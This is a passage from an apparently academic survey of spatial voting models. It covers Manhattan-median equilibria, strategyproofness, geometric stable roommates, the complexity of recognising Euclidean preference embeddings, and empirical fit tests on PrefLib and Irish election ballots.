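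The protection also depends on several voters having exactly the same position. If the number of voters is odd and only one of them is at the tested point, it is enough to check that the others can be paired so that the two voters in each pair lie in opposite directions from the point. This check is fast in any number of dimensions. De Berg and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to n log n for n voters in any fixed dimension, provided no two voters share a position. Voters do share positions in a parliament where disciplined parties vote as blocks, so the hard case is plausible. But a parliament divided over two or three issues is still easy to analyse.

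De Berg and colleagues also ask how few voters one must ignore for an unbeaten point to exist. This amounts to Young's rule with every point of the plane as a candidate, although they do not describe it that way. In the example, ignoring D is enough. The other four voters form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross at about (2.6, 4.3), and no line through the crossing has more than two of them on one side. In general, the point must be at a voter's position or where two lines through pairs of voters cross. That leaves a number of points proportional to n⁴, and the algorithm takes time proportional to n⁴ in any fixed dimension. But nobody knows whether Young winners are easy to find when the candidates are a finite list of points in the plane.

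### The Manhattan median

With Manhattan distance in the plane, the coordinatewise median is always unbeaten. The table compares the median of the five voters, (3, 4), with the nearby point (3.1, 4.3).

| Voter | Straight-line distance to (3, 4) | to (3.1, 4.3) | Manhattan distance to (3, 4) | to (3.1, 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 5) | 2.24 | 2.21 | 3 | 2.8 |
| B (2, 1) | 3.16 | 3.48 | 4 | 4.4 |
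| C (3, 7) | 3 | 2.70 | 3 | 2.8 |
| D (6, 4) | 3 | 2.92 | 3 | 3.2 |
| E (8, 2) | 5.39 | 5.41 | 7 | 7.2 |

With straight-line distance, A, C and D prefer the new point, so the median loses 3 to 2. With Manhattan distance, D prefers the median, which wins 3 to 2. D is directly to the right of the median, so a small move upwards from the median hardly changes the straight-line distance to her, while a small move to the right shortens it by almost the full length of the move. Manhattan distance counts both moves in full, and the upward move is larger, so the new point is farther from her than the median is.

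The general argument is similar. Suppose a rival point is a units to the right of the median and b units above it, with b larger than a. At least half the voters are level with the median or below it. For them, the rival is b units farther away vertically and at most a units closer horizontally, so they all prefer the median. If a and b are equal, only voters both to the right of the median and above it can prefer the rival. At most half the voters are to the right and at most half are above, so the voters who are both cannot outnumber those who are neither, all of whom prefer the median.

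Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor published this result for any number of dimensions in 1971. Kats and Nitzan showed in *More on Decision Rules and Policy Outcomes* (1977) that Rae and Taylor's proof is correct in the plane but that the result is false in three or more dimensions. Humphreys and Laver's *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (2009) also credits Wendell and Thorson's *Some Generalizations of Social Decisions under Majority Rule* (1974) with an independent proof for the plane.

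Humphreys and Laver give a counterexample in three dimensions with voters at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and two more at (−1, −1, −1). The median is (0, 0, 0). The first three voters are at distance 2 from it but at distance 1 from (1, 1, 1), so (1, 1, 1) wins by 3 to 2. In moving from the median to (1, 1, 1), each of these three voters loses one unit on one axis and gains one on each of the other two. This is impossible in the plane, where there is only one other axis.

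No other point is unbeaten in this example either. If a point is not at the median on some axis, moving it to the median along that axis brings it closer to a majority of voters. So with Manhattan distance too, the median is the only point worth testing when the number of voters is odd. The result of a small move away from the median depends only on which side of it each voter is on along each axis. De Berg and colleagues can therefore test the median in time proportional to n for any fixed number of dimensions.

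Humphreys and Laver estimated how often the median is unbeaten when voters' positions come from independent normal distributions. With three voters, the median is always unbeaten, in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the estimate is 66% with five voters and 25% with fifteen. In five dimensions with eleven voters, it is below 1%. Correlation between the issues raises the probability, but only modestly in many dimensions. With seven voters in six dimensions, a correlation of 0.9 raises it from below 1% to just above 5%. An unbeaten point survives small changes in voters' positions, unlike an unbeaten point under straight-line distance.

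How much this matters in politics depends on whether voters judge positions by Manhattan distance. Humphreys and Laver cite studies of Norwegian and American voters in which Manhattan distance fits attitudes to parties and candidates better than straight-line distance, but they regard the question as open. All voters must also give the issues the same relative weights. De Berg and colleagues show that if each voter has her own weights, an unbeaten point may not exist even in the plane.

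### Why a list of candidates is different

The median may not be one of the candidates. In the earlier three-voter cycle, the voters were at (4, 3), (0, 4) and (1, 0), and the candidates a, b and c were at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). The coordinatewise median is (1, 3). With Manhattan distance, it beats b and c by 2 to 1. It also beats a, since one voter prefers it and the other two are indifferent. But no candidate is at (1, 3), and the three candidates still form a cycle. Electing the candidate nearest to the median does not help, because that candidate is b, who loses to a.

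The hardness proofs for Kemeny rankings in the Manhattan plane therefore don't conflict with the ease of finding an unbeaten point, which requires only sorting two lists of numbers. The proofs concern the order of the listed candidates, and the unbeaten point gives little information about that order.

### Lying about one's position

If a council always adopts the coordinatewise median of the positions its members report, no single member can gain by lying. Suppose voter A's x-coordinate is 1 and the median is 3. She would like the median to move left, but any report of 3 or less leaves it where it is, and a report above 3 moves it right, away from her. The same happens on the other axis. Whatever she reports, the honest result lies between her ideal point and the dishonest result on every axis, so it is at least as close to her with either distance. This works in any number of dimensions,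 and a computer can't help a manipulator because no profitable lie exists.

The argument works only if preferences are single-peaked in the multidimensional sense described earlier. If one point lies between a voter's ideal and a second point on every axis, she must prefer the first point to the second. Suppose the axes are changes to two budget items, and a voter with ideal (0, 0) cares mainly about keeping the total unchanged. The other two voters report (1, −1) and (1, 1). If she reports her ideal honestly, the median is (1, 0) and the total rises by 1. If she reports (0, −1), the median is (1, −1) and the total stays the same, which she prefers.

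Border and Jordan in 1983, and Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti in 1993, proved results in the opposite direction, showing in somewhat different settings that a rule nobody can manipulate must decide each axis separately, using a median or a generalisation of it. When the alternatives are a finite list of points in the plane, this way of avoiding manipulation is not available in general. For example, voters can rank three candidates at the corners of a triangle in all six possible orders, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies in full.

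The two distances also differ in whether a group of voters can gain by misreporting together. With straight-line distance, A, C and D can all report (3.1, 4.3), which makes that point the median and leaves all three better off. With Manhattan distance in the plane, no group can make all its members better off. Suppose a group moves the median by b on one axis and by no more than b on the other. The group must include a member who, on the first axis, was level with the old median or on the side the median moves away from. Her distance from the median grows by b on that axis and shrinks by at most b on the other, so she is no better off. In three dimensions, a group can make all its members better off, since the first three voters in the counterexample can all report (1, 1, 1).

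### Pairing the closest two

Distance also provides a solution when people choose each other. In the stable roommates problem, an even number of people rank one another as roommates. A pairing is stable if no two people would both rather live together than with their assigned roommates.

Some rankings allow no stable pairing. Suppose a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, c prefers a to b, and all three rank d last. If a lives with d and b lives with c, then a and c would both rather live with each other. By symmetry, the other two pairings fail too. If nobody is indifferent between two potential roommates, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a stable pairing exists. Ronn proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-complete when ties are allowed.

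If each person is a point and prefers closer people, a stable pairing always exists. Chen and Roy (2022), in *Multi-Dimensional Stable Roommates in 2-Dimensional Euclidean Space*, credit Arkin and co-authors (2009) with the method, which repeatedly pairs the two closest people and removes them. Of any two people who are not roommates, one was paired while the other was still available. The one paired first therefore has a roommate at least as close as the other person and has no reason to leave, so the pairing is stable.

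The argument still works when distances are tied, because it only requires a partner to be at least as close as the alternatives. If several pairs tie for closest, the algorithm can start with any of them. The argument also works with Manhattan distance and in any number of dimensions, since it only uses the fact that a is as far from b as b is from a. This symmetry rules out the cycle above, in which a's preference would make the distance ab shorter than ac, c's would make ac shorter than bc, and b's would make bc shorter than ab.

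A stable pairing may not minimize the total distance between partners. If four people are at 0, 3, 5 and 9 on a line, the algorithm pairs 3 with 5 and 0 with 9, for a total distance of 11. Pairing 0 with 3 and 5 with 9 reduces the total to 7, but the people at 3 and 5 would leave their partners to live together.

The earlier result that every profile has an embedding in enough dimensions doesn't apply to the rankings with no stable pairing, because it uses separate points for voters and candidates. Here each person is both, so one point has to represent both what she is like and what she wants. If each person could have two points, the cycle would be possible even in the plane.

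### Groups of three

The method stops working if rooms hold three people. Chen and Roy assume that each person wants to minimize the total distance to her roommates. An assignment is stable if no three people would all be better off sharing a room. The distance between two people is the same for both, but three roommates can have three different totals, so there may be no group that is best for all its members.

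Arkin and co-authors found an arrangement in the plane with no stable assignment. Five people, numbered 1 to 5, stand at the corners of a regular pentagon. Outside each side is another person, slightly closer to one end of it. For example, suppose the sides have length 10 and the person outside the side from 1 to 2 is 12 from person 1 and 14 from person 2. If these three share a room, the distances to roommates total 22 for person 1, 24 for person 2 and 26 for the outsider. The other sides follow the same pattern, so each person at a corner prefers sharing this kind of room with the person at the next corner to sharing one with the person at the previous corner. Two more people, far away, bring the total to twelve.

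Suppose 1 and 2 share a room with their outsider, 3 and 4 share another with theirs, and 5 is left with people further away. Person 4 can then reduce her total from 24 to 22 by joining 5 and the outsider next to them, who both gain too. Person 3 now lacks a good room, so 2 leaves 1 to join 3, then 5 leaves 4 to join 1, and so on around the pentagon. Arkin and co-authors also showed that an approximately stable assignment always exists, and asked how hard it is to find an exactly stable one when one exists.

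Chen and Roy answered this more than a decade later by proving that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete in the plane. Their reduction starts from a version of exact cover by three-sets, the problem used in the 1989 proof for Dodgson's rule. Each item becomes a person in the middle of three neighbours, one for each triple that contains the item. The middle person shares a room with two of these neighbours, and the remaining neighbour corresponds to the triple that covers the item.

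A chain of people carries this choice to the triple. It alternates between single people and couples who stand almost at the same point, and each couple shares a room with the single person on one side. If the neighbour at the start of the chain is left over, the first couple takes her, every later couple takes the single person behind it, and the last single person remains free. Otherwise, every couple takes the single person ahead of it. The three single people at the ends of a triple's chains can share a room only if all three are free, which means that all three items have chosen this triple. Modified pentagons attached to the chains prevent other arrangements. In each pentagon, two extra people stand near one of the outsiders, and the pentagon is stable only if that outsider shares a room with them.

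Chen and Roy extended the proof to every fixed group size of three or more, using other pentagon-like arrangements for odd and even sizes. The problem remains hard in higher dimensions.

Symmetry can still guarantee a stable assignment into groups of three if preferences are coarser than distances. In *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences* (2021), each person either likes or does not like each other person, and wants to room with as many people she likes as possible. Deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete in general. But if liking is always mutual, a stable assignment always exists, and an algorithm finds one in time proportional to the cube of the number of people.

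## Finding an embedding, and whether real elections have one

Several of the algorithms described so far, such as the search for the best ranking that fits an embedding, need coordinates as well as rankings. Voters normally submit only rankings, so somebody would first have to work out the coordinates. In one dimension, some calculations, such as finding a Kemeny ranking, don't need them.

### Recovering positions on a line

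On a line, a voter prefers a to b if she is on a's side of their midpoint, (a + b)/2. Once the order of the candidates is fixed, each preference therefore becomes a linear inequality. Solving a linear programme then either gives positions for all the voters and candidates or shows that none exist with that order.

The hard part is choosing the order of the candidates, because a profile can be single-peaked on several orders and only some of them may allow an embedding. Elkind and colleagues give the example of two voters with the rankings bcad and cbda. These are single-peaked on the order a, b, c, d, and placing the candidates at −4, −1, 1 and 4 and the voters at −1 and 1 gives these rankings. They are also single-peaked on the order d, b, c, a, but no positions in that order give them. The first voter would have to be to the left of the second because she prefers b to c and the second prefers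 c to b. She would also have to be to the right of the second because she prefers a to d and the second prefers d to a.

In 1994, Doignon and Falmagne found a way to avoid the bad orders. A voter far to the left of everyone would rank the candidates from left to right, and a voter far to the right would rank them in reverse. Adding these two imaginary voters at the ends must therefore leave the profile single-crossing. Suppose the real voters' rankings are bcad and cbda. With the order a, b, c, d, the four rankings are abcd, bcad, cbda and dcba, and opinion on each pair switches once. With d, b, c, a, they are dbca, bcad, cbda and acbd, and opinion on a and d switches three times. Every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing has an order that passes this test, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. If the linear programme fails for that order, it would fail for every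 other order.

Doignon and Falmagne wrote for psychologists, who call the problem unidimensional unfolding, and voting researchers overlooked their algorithm for years. Knoblauch published another in 2010, and Elkind and Faliszewski a third in 2014. All three algorithms end by solving a linear programme, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can avoid this step.

Some domains can also be recognised by checking for forbidden patterns. For example, a profile is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of two small patterns. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger proved in 2015 that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterises 1-Euclidean preferences, because there are arbitrarily large profiles that do not fit on a line but would fit if any one voter or candidate were removed. The linear programme handles these profiles as easily as any others.

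### Why the plane is harder

In the plane, a voter at v prefers a to b when

2vₓ(bₓ − aₓ) + 2v_y(b_y − a_y) < bₓ² + b_y² − aₓ² − a_y².

The condition that a voter is closer to one candidate than to another is a linear inequality in the voter's two coordinates if the candidates' positions are given. If the positions are unknown, the inequality contains products of unknowns. Fixing the order of the points along each axis does not remove these products, so the method for embedding an election on a line does not work in two dimensions.

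In *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, Peters proved that for every fixed number of dimensions of two or more, recognition is ∃R-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in ∃R.

The proof uses arrangements of straight lines. Given some lines on a page, it is easy to record which side of each line a region is on. The reverse problem is to decide, given a list of such records, whether any set of straight lines has regions that match them. Peters turns each line i into a pair of candidates, aᵢ and bᵢ, and each record into a voter. Every voter ranks a₁ and b₁ in the top two places, a₂ and b₂ in the next two, and so on. Her order within each pair shows which side of the corresponding line the region is on.

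If the profile has an embedding, the bisectors of the pairs are the required lines. Conversely, if the lines exist, one can place the voters close together in their regions and put aᵢ and bᵢ far away as mirror images across line i. Each pair goes further out than the one before, so every voter ranks the pairs in the right order.

With three pairs of candidates, for example, there are eight ways to rank the two candidates within each pair, and a profile may have one voter for each way. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so this profile is not 2-Euclidean, although any seven of its eight voters can be placed in the plane. With more lines, counting regions is not enough, because some lists of regions match a set of wavy lines, any two of which cross once, but no set of straight lines. A theorem of Mnëv from the 1980s implies that deciding whether a list matches a set of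 straight lines is ∃R-complete.

All the profiles in this proof are single-peaked (with three pairs, one suitable order of the candidates is a₃, a₂, a₁, b₁, b₂, b₃), so Kemeny rankings and Chamberlin–Courant committees are easy to compute for them. Deciding whether they can be embedded in the plane is nevertheless ∃R-complete. The difficulty of recognising a domain therefore indicates little about the difficulty of finding winners for these profiles.

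Peters showed that some 2-Euclidean profiles need coordinates whose number of binary digits grows exponentially with the number of voters and candidates, whatever embedding one chooses. Arrangements of lines can force one length to be the square of another, and repeated squaring quickly produces huge numbers. Squaring 2 forty times gives a number with more than a trillion binary digits. So no polynomial-time algorithm can write out an embedding for every 2-Euclidean profile, even if P equals NP.

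In any fixed number of dimensions from two upwards, forbidden patterns help even less than on a line. No finite list is complete, and the patterns in any complete infinite list must be hard to recognise unless ∃R is contained in coNP, which few experts expect. Deciding whether an embedding exists is also ∃R-complete for approval ballots, whether or not all voters have the same radius.

### Manhattan distance

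With Manhattan distance, knowing the order of the points along each axis is enough. Suppose a is above a voter and to her right, and b is above her and to her left. Her distance to a is (aₓ − vₓ) + (a_y − v_y), and her distance to b is (vₓ − bₓ) + (b_y − v_y). She prefers a when

aₓ + a_y + bₓ − b_y < 2vₓ,

which contains no products. Every other preference also becomes a linear inequality once the orders are fixed, so a linear programme can look for the positions.

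Recognition is therefore in NP for any number of dimensions. A short proof that an embedding exists consists of one order of the voters and candidates for each axis, which can be checked by solving the linear programme. For ℓ∞ distance, the proof must also give, for each voter and candidate, the axis on which they differ most. The positions never need exponentially many digits, because they come from a linear programme.

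Recognition is thus easier with Manhattan distance than with straight-line distance, unless NP equals ∃R. Elkind and colleagues list as an open problem whether recognition with Manhattan distance is NP-hard, and nobody seems to have settled this since. A polynomial-time algorithm remains possible, but it would have to avoid trying every order of the voters and candidates along the axes. Ten voters and ten candidates can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders along each axis, or 5.9 × 10³⁶ combinations for two axes.

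### Tests that work in practice

A worst-case result like Peters's does not show how hard real profiles are. Peters also ran a general solver for polynomial inequalities on profiles from the PrefLib library, allowing an hour for each. It decided only trivial profiles with three candidates.

Psychologists and statisticians have long had programs that place voters and candidates so as to minimise error. These programs tend to put all the candidates on a circle and all the voters near its centre. This result is useless because every voter is then almost equally far from every candidate, which makes the measured error tiny whatever the rankings are.

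*Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2023) combines quick tests that can rule out an embedding in the plane with a random search for one. The tests look at small sets of candidates. Four candidates can have at most 18 different rankings in the plane, and up to renaming there are only three possible sets of 18. If the voters' rankings of some four candidates fit within none of these sets, the whole profile has no embedding. The search places the candidates at random, lists the rankings that the placement allows, and checks whether they include all the voters' rankings under some renaming of the candidates. To save time, it uses the fact that any candidate ranked last by some voter must be at a corner of the smallest convex shape containing all the candidates. It can handle at most nine candidates because it stores every renaming of the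 profile.

Dvořák and colleagues added two faster tests for ruling out an embedding. One checks for a pattern of three voters and eight candidates that Bogomolnaia and Laslier had shown to be impossible in the plane. In this pattern, one candidate is x, and for every non-empty group of the three voters there is another candidate whom exactly the voters in that group prefer to x. In a planar embedding, the candidates a voter prefers to x would lie inside the circle centered on her that passes through x. The seven other candidates would therefore need seven different regions, each inside at least one circle. But three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, and one of those is outside all three circles.

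The other test concerns the voters' positions. If only one voter prefers a to b, the bisector of a and b separates her from everyone else, so she is at a corner of the smallest convex polygon containing the voters. If two such voters are also the only ones who prefer some candidate c to another candidate d, they must be neighbouring corners. No corner has more than two neighbours, so if a voter would need three, the voters cannot all be placed in the plane.

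For example, four voters cannot fit in the plane if, for every way to split them into two groups, some pair of candidates splits them that way. If one voter were inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line could separate her from them. If all four were corners of a quadrilateral, no line could separate two opposite corners from the other two, because the diagonals cross.

Before running these tests, the program removes candidates who don't affect whether an embedding exists. A candidate whom everyone ranks last can be removed because she can always be placed far away from everyone else. Candidate b can be removed if every voter ranks b immediately above c and there is a third candidate a whom every voter prefers to both. Every voter is then closer to a than to c, so b can be placed a small step from c towards a, which is slightly closer to every voter than c is. These rules and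 a version for small blocks of candidates simplified 802 profiles, two of which lost 27 candidates each.

Two slower methods deal with some of the remaining profiles. The first is an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for whether each possible ranking has a region in the plane. Its constraints are conditions that straight bisectors always satisfy, such as the maximum number of regions. If no choice of regions meets all the constraints, the profile has no embedding in the plane, but a solution does not prove that an embedding exists. The second method is a quadratic programme that solves for the coordinates of the voters and candidates. Dvořák and colleagues made it much more effective by confining these coordinates to a small box and doubling the box whenever the solver found no solution. It found embeddings for profiles with up to 24 candidates or 12 voters.

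### What the tests found

The tests covered every PrefLib profile in which all voters rank all the candidates without ties.

| Result | Escoffier and colleagues | Dvořák and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not 2-Euclidean | 7,086 | 7,300 |
| 2-Euclidean | 312 | 383 |
| Undecided | 343 | 60 |
| Total | 7,741 | 7,743 |

About 94% of the profiles do not fit the plane and 5% do. For 98.7% of the profiles, the fastest method determined in under a second whether the profile fits. The test based on corners alone ruled out 7,128 profiles, so most real profiles fail for a simple reason involving only a few voters at a time, and the constructions that make recognition hard in theory rarely matter here.

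Some small profiles are still undecided. Sixteen have three voters and at least 100 candidates each, but the other 44 have at most 17 voters and 23 candidates, and one of these has only six of each.

Most of the profiles that fit are so small that, by the results described earlier, every profile of their size fits the plane. Escoffier and colleagues counted how many of the larger ones fit:

| Candidates | Profiles that do not fit automatically | Embedding found |
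|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 7 | 22 | 5 |
| 8 | 27 | 1 |

Few of these profiles are political elections. More than half of the 7,743 come from a single collection of data on sports seasons, and 642 are based on Spotify data. The results also vary by source. At least 56 of the 96 boxing profiles fit, compared with two of the Spotify profiles. The overall figure of 5% is therefore a poor estimate for elections to public office.

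Escoffier and colleagues found that, when eight candidates are ranked at random, almost every profile of up to four voters fits the plane and almost none with more than six does. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) explains part of this by calculating how often random rankings contain the cycle abcd, bcda, cdab, dabc, which does not fit the plane. With 100 random voters, the probability that all four of these rankings appear for any four given candidates is about 94%. Eight candidates contain two separate groups of four, so the probability that at least one group has such a cycle is at least 99.7%. The same calculation works in d dimensions with cycles of d + 2 candidates, and the probability of finding a cycle falls quickly as d increases.

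When there are many candidates, the plane allows only a small share of all possible rankings. Real voters do not choose rankings at random, but a few who make mistakes, or who care about something the two dimensions do not capture, can be enough to prevent an exact fit.

The one-dimensional domains, which help most with computation, are even narrower. Algorithms that rely on this structure are guaranteed to be fast and correct only when a profile fits it exactly, and profiles from real elections rarely do.

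The practical loss is smaller than this suggests, because some useful properties are more common than the structures that guarantee them. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found majority cycles to be rare in real elections. Without a cycle, a Kemeny ranking is easy to find whether or not the profile fits on a line, so there is no need to check first.

### Near fits

In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) measured how close ballots from two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election come to being single-peaked. They looked for the order of candidates on which the most ballots are single-peaked, then for the best pair of orders under the two-dimensional definition given earlier.

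| Complete ballots that fit | Dublin West (9 candidates) | Dublin North (12 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 109 of 3,800 (2.9%) | 14 of 3,662 (0.4%) |
| Two axes | 2,498 (65.7%) | 1,732 (47.3%) |
| Two axes, ignoring up to two candidates on each ballot | 3,788 (99.7%) | 3,436 (93.8%) |
| Two axes, ignoring up to three | 3,800 (100%) | 3,645 (99.5%) |

One axis clearly does not describe these voters, even if we ignore a few candidates on each ballot. With two ignored per ballot, Sui and colleagues still needed 31 different axes to cover everyone in Dublin West. The ballots do have some one-dimensional structure, since the 2.9% that fit one axis is about 40 times the share of random rankings that would fit a given order of nine candidates.

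The success of two axes is harder to interpret, because two-dimensional single-peakedness rules out few rankings. Sui and colleagues give an example in which five candidates have the orders d, c, a, b, e and a, b, d, e, c. Only b is between the same two candidates, a and e, on both axes, so a voter whose favourite is a must prefer b to e, and a voter whose favourite is e must prefer b to a. This leaves 96 of the 120 possible rankings, compared with at most 46 for an embedding in the plane and 16 for a single axis. With three axes, every profile of up to 16 candidates is single-peaked, so both Irish elections would fit perfectly however people voted.

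Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a better fit comes with less predictive power. It also gives algorithms less structure to exploit. For example, a definition that accepts every four-candidate profile with two axes cannot rule out majority cycles.

Escoffier and colleagues measured near fits using actual positions in the plane. For each PrefLib profile with five to eight candidates, they started with the most common ranking and kept adding the next most common until their program could no longer find an embedding. The rankings they kept covered on average about 87% of voters with five candidates, about 60% with six or seven, and 42% with eight. These figures are minimums, since better methods might find larger groups. But part of each fit is automatic, because any three rankings of up to seven candidates fit the plane, and three rankings are already 60% of a profile with five voters.

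A near fit can still help find a compromise ranking. Searching the rankings that fit the map for the one with the fewest disagreements requires the candidates' positions and the majority margins, but not the voters' positions, so the search can also count the ballots of voters who do not fit. But the guarantee weakens when fewer voters fit. If a share s of them fit, applying the earlier argument to the fitting voter closest to the Kemeny ranking shows that the result has at most 1 + 1/s times the minimum number of disagreements. This factor is 2 if everyone fits and about 2.7 if 60% do. Choosing the best of the voters' own rankings guarantees a factor of 2 without a map.

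Near fits help less in committee elections. The algorithms for almost single-peaked profiles slow down sharply with each voter who doesn't fit the axis, and in Dublin West the best axis would not fit 97% of the voters who ranked every candidate.
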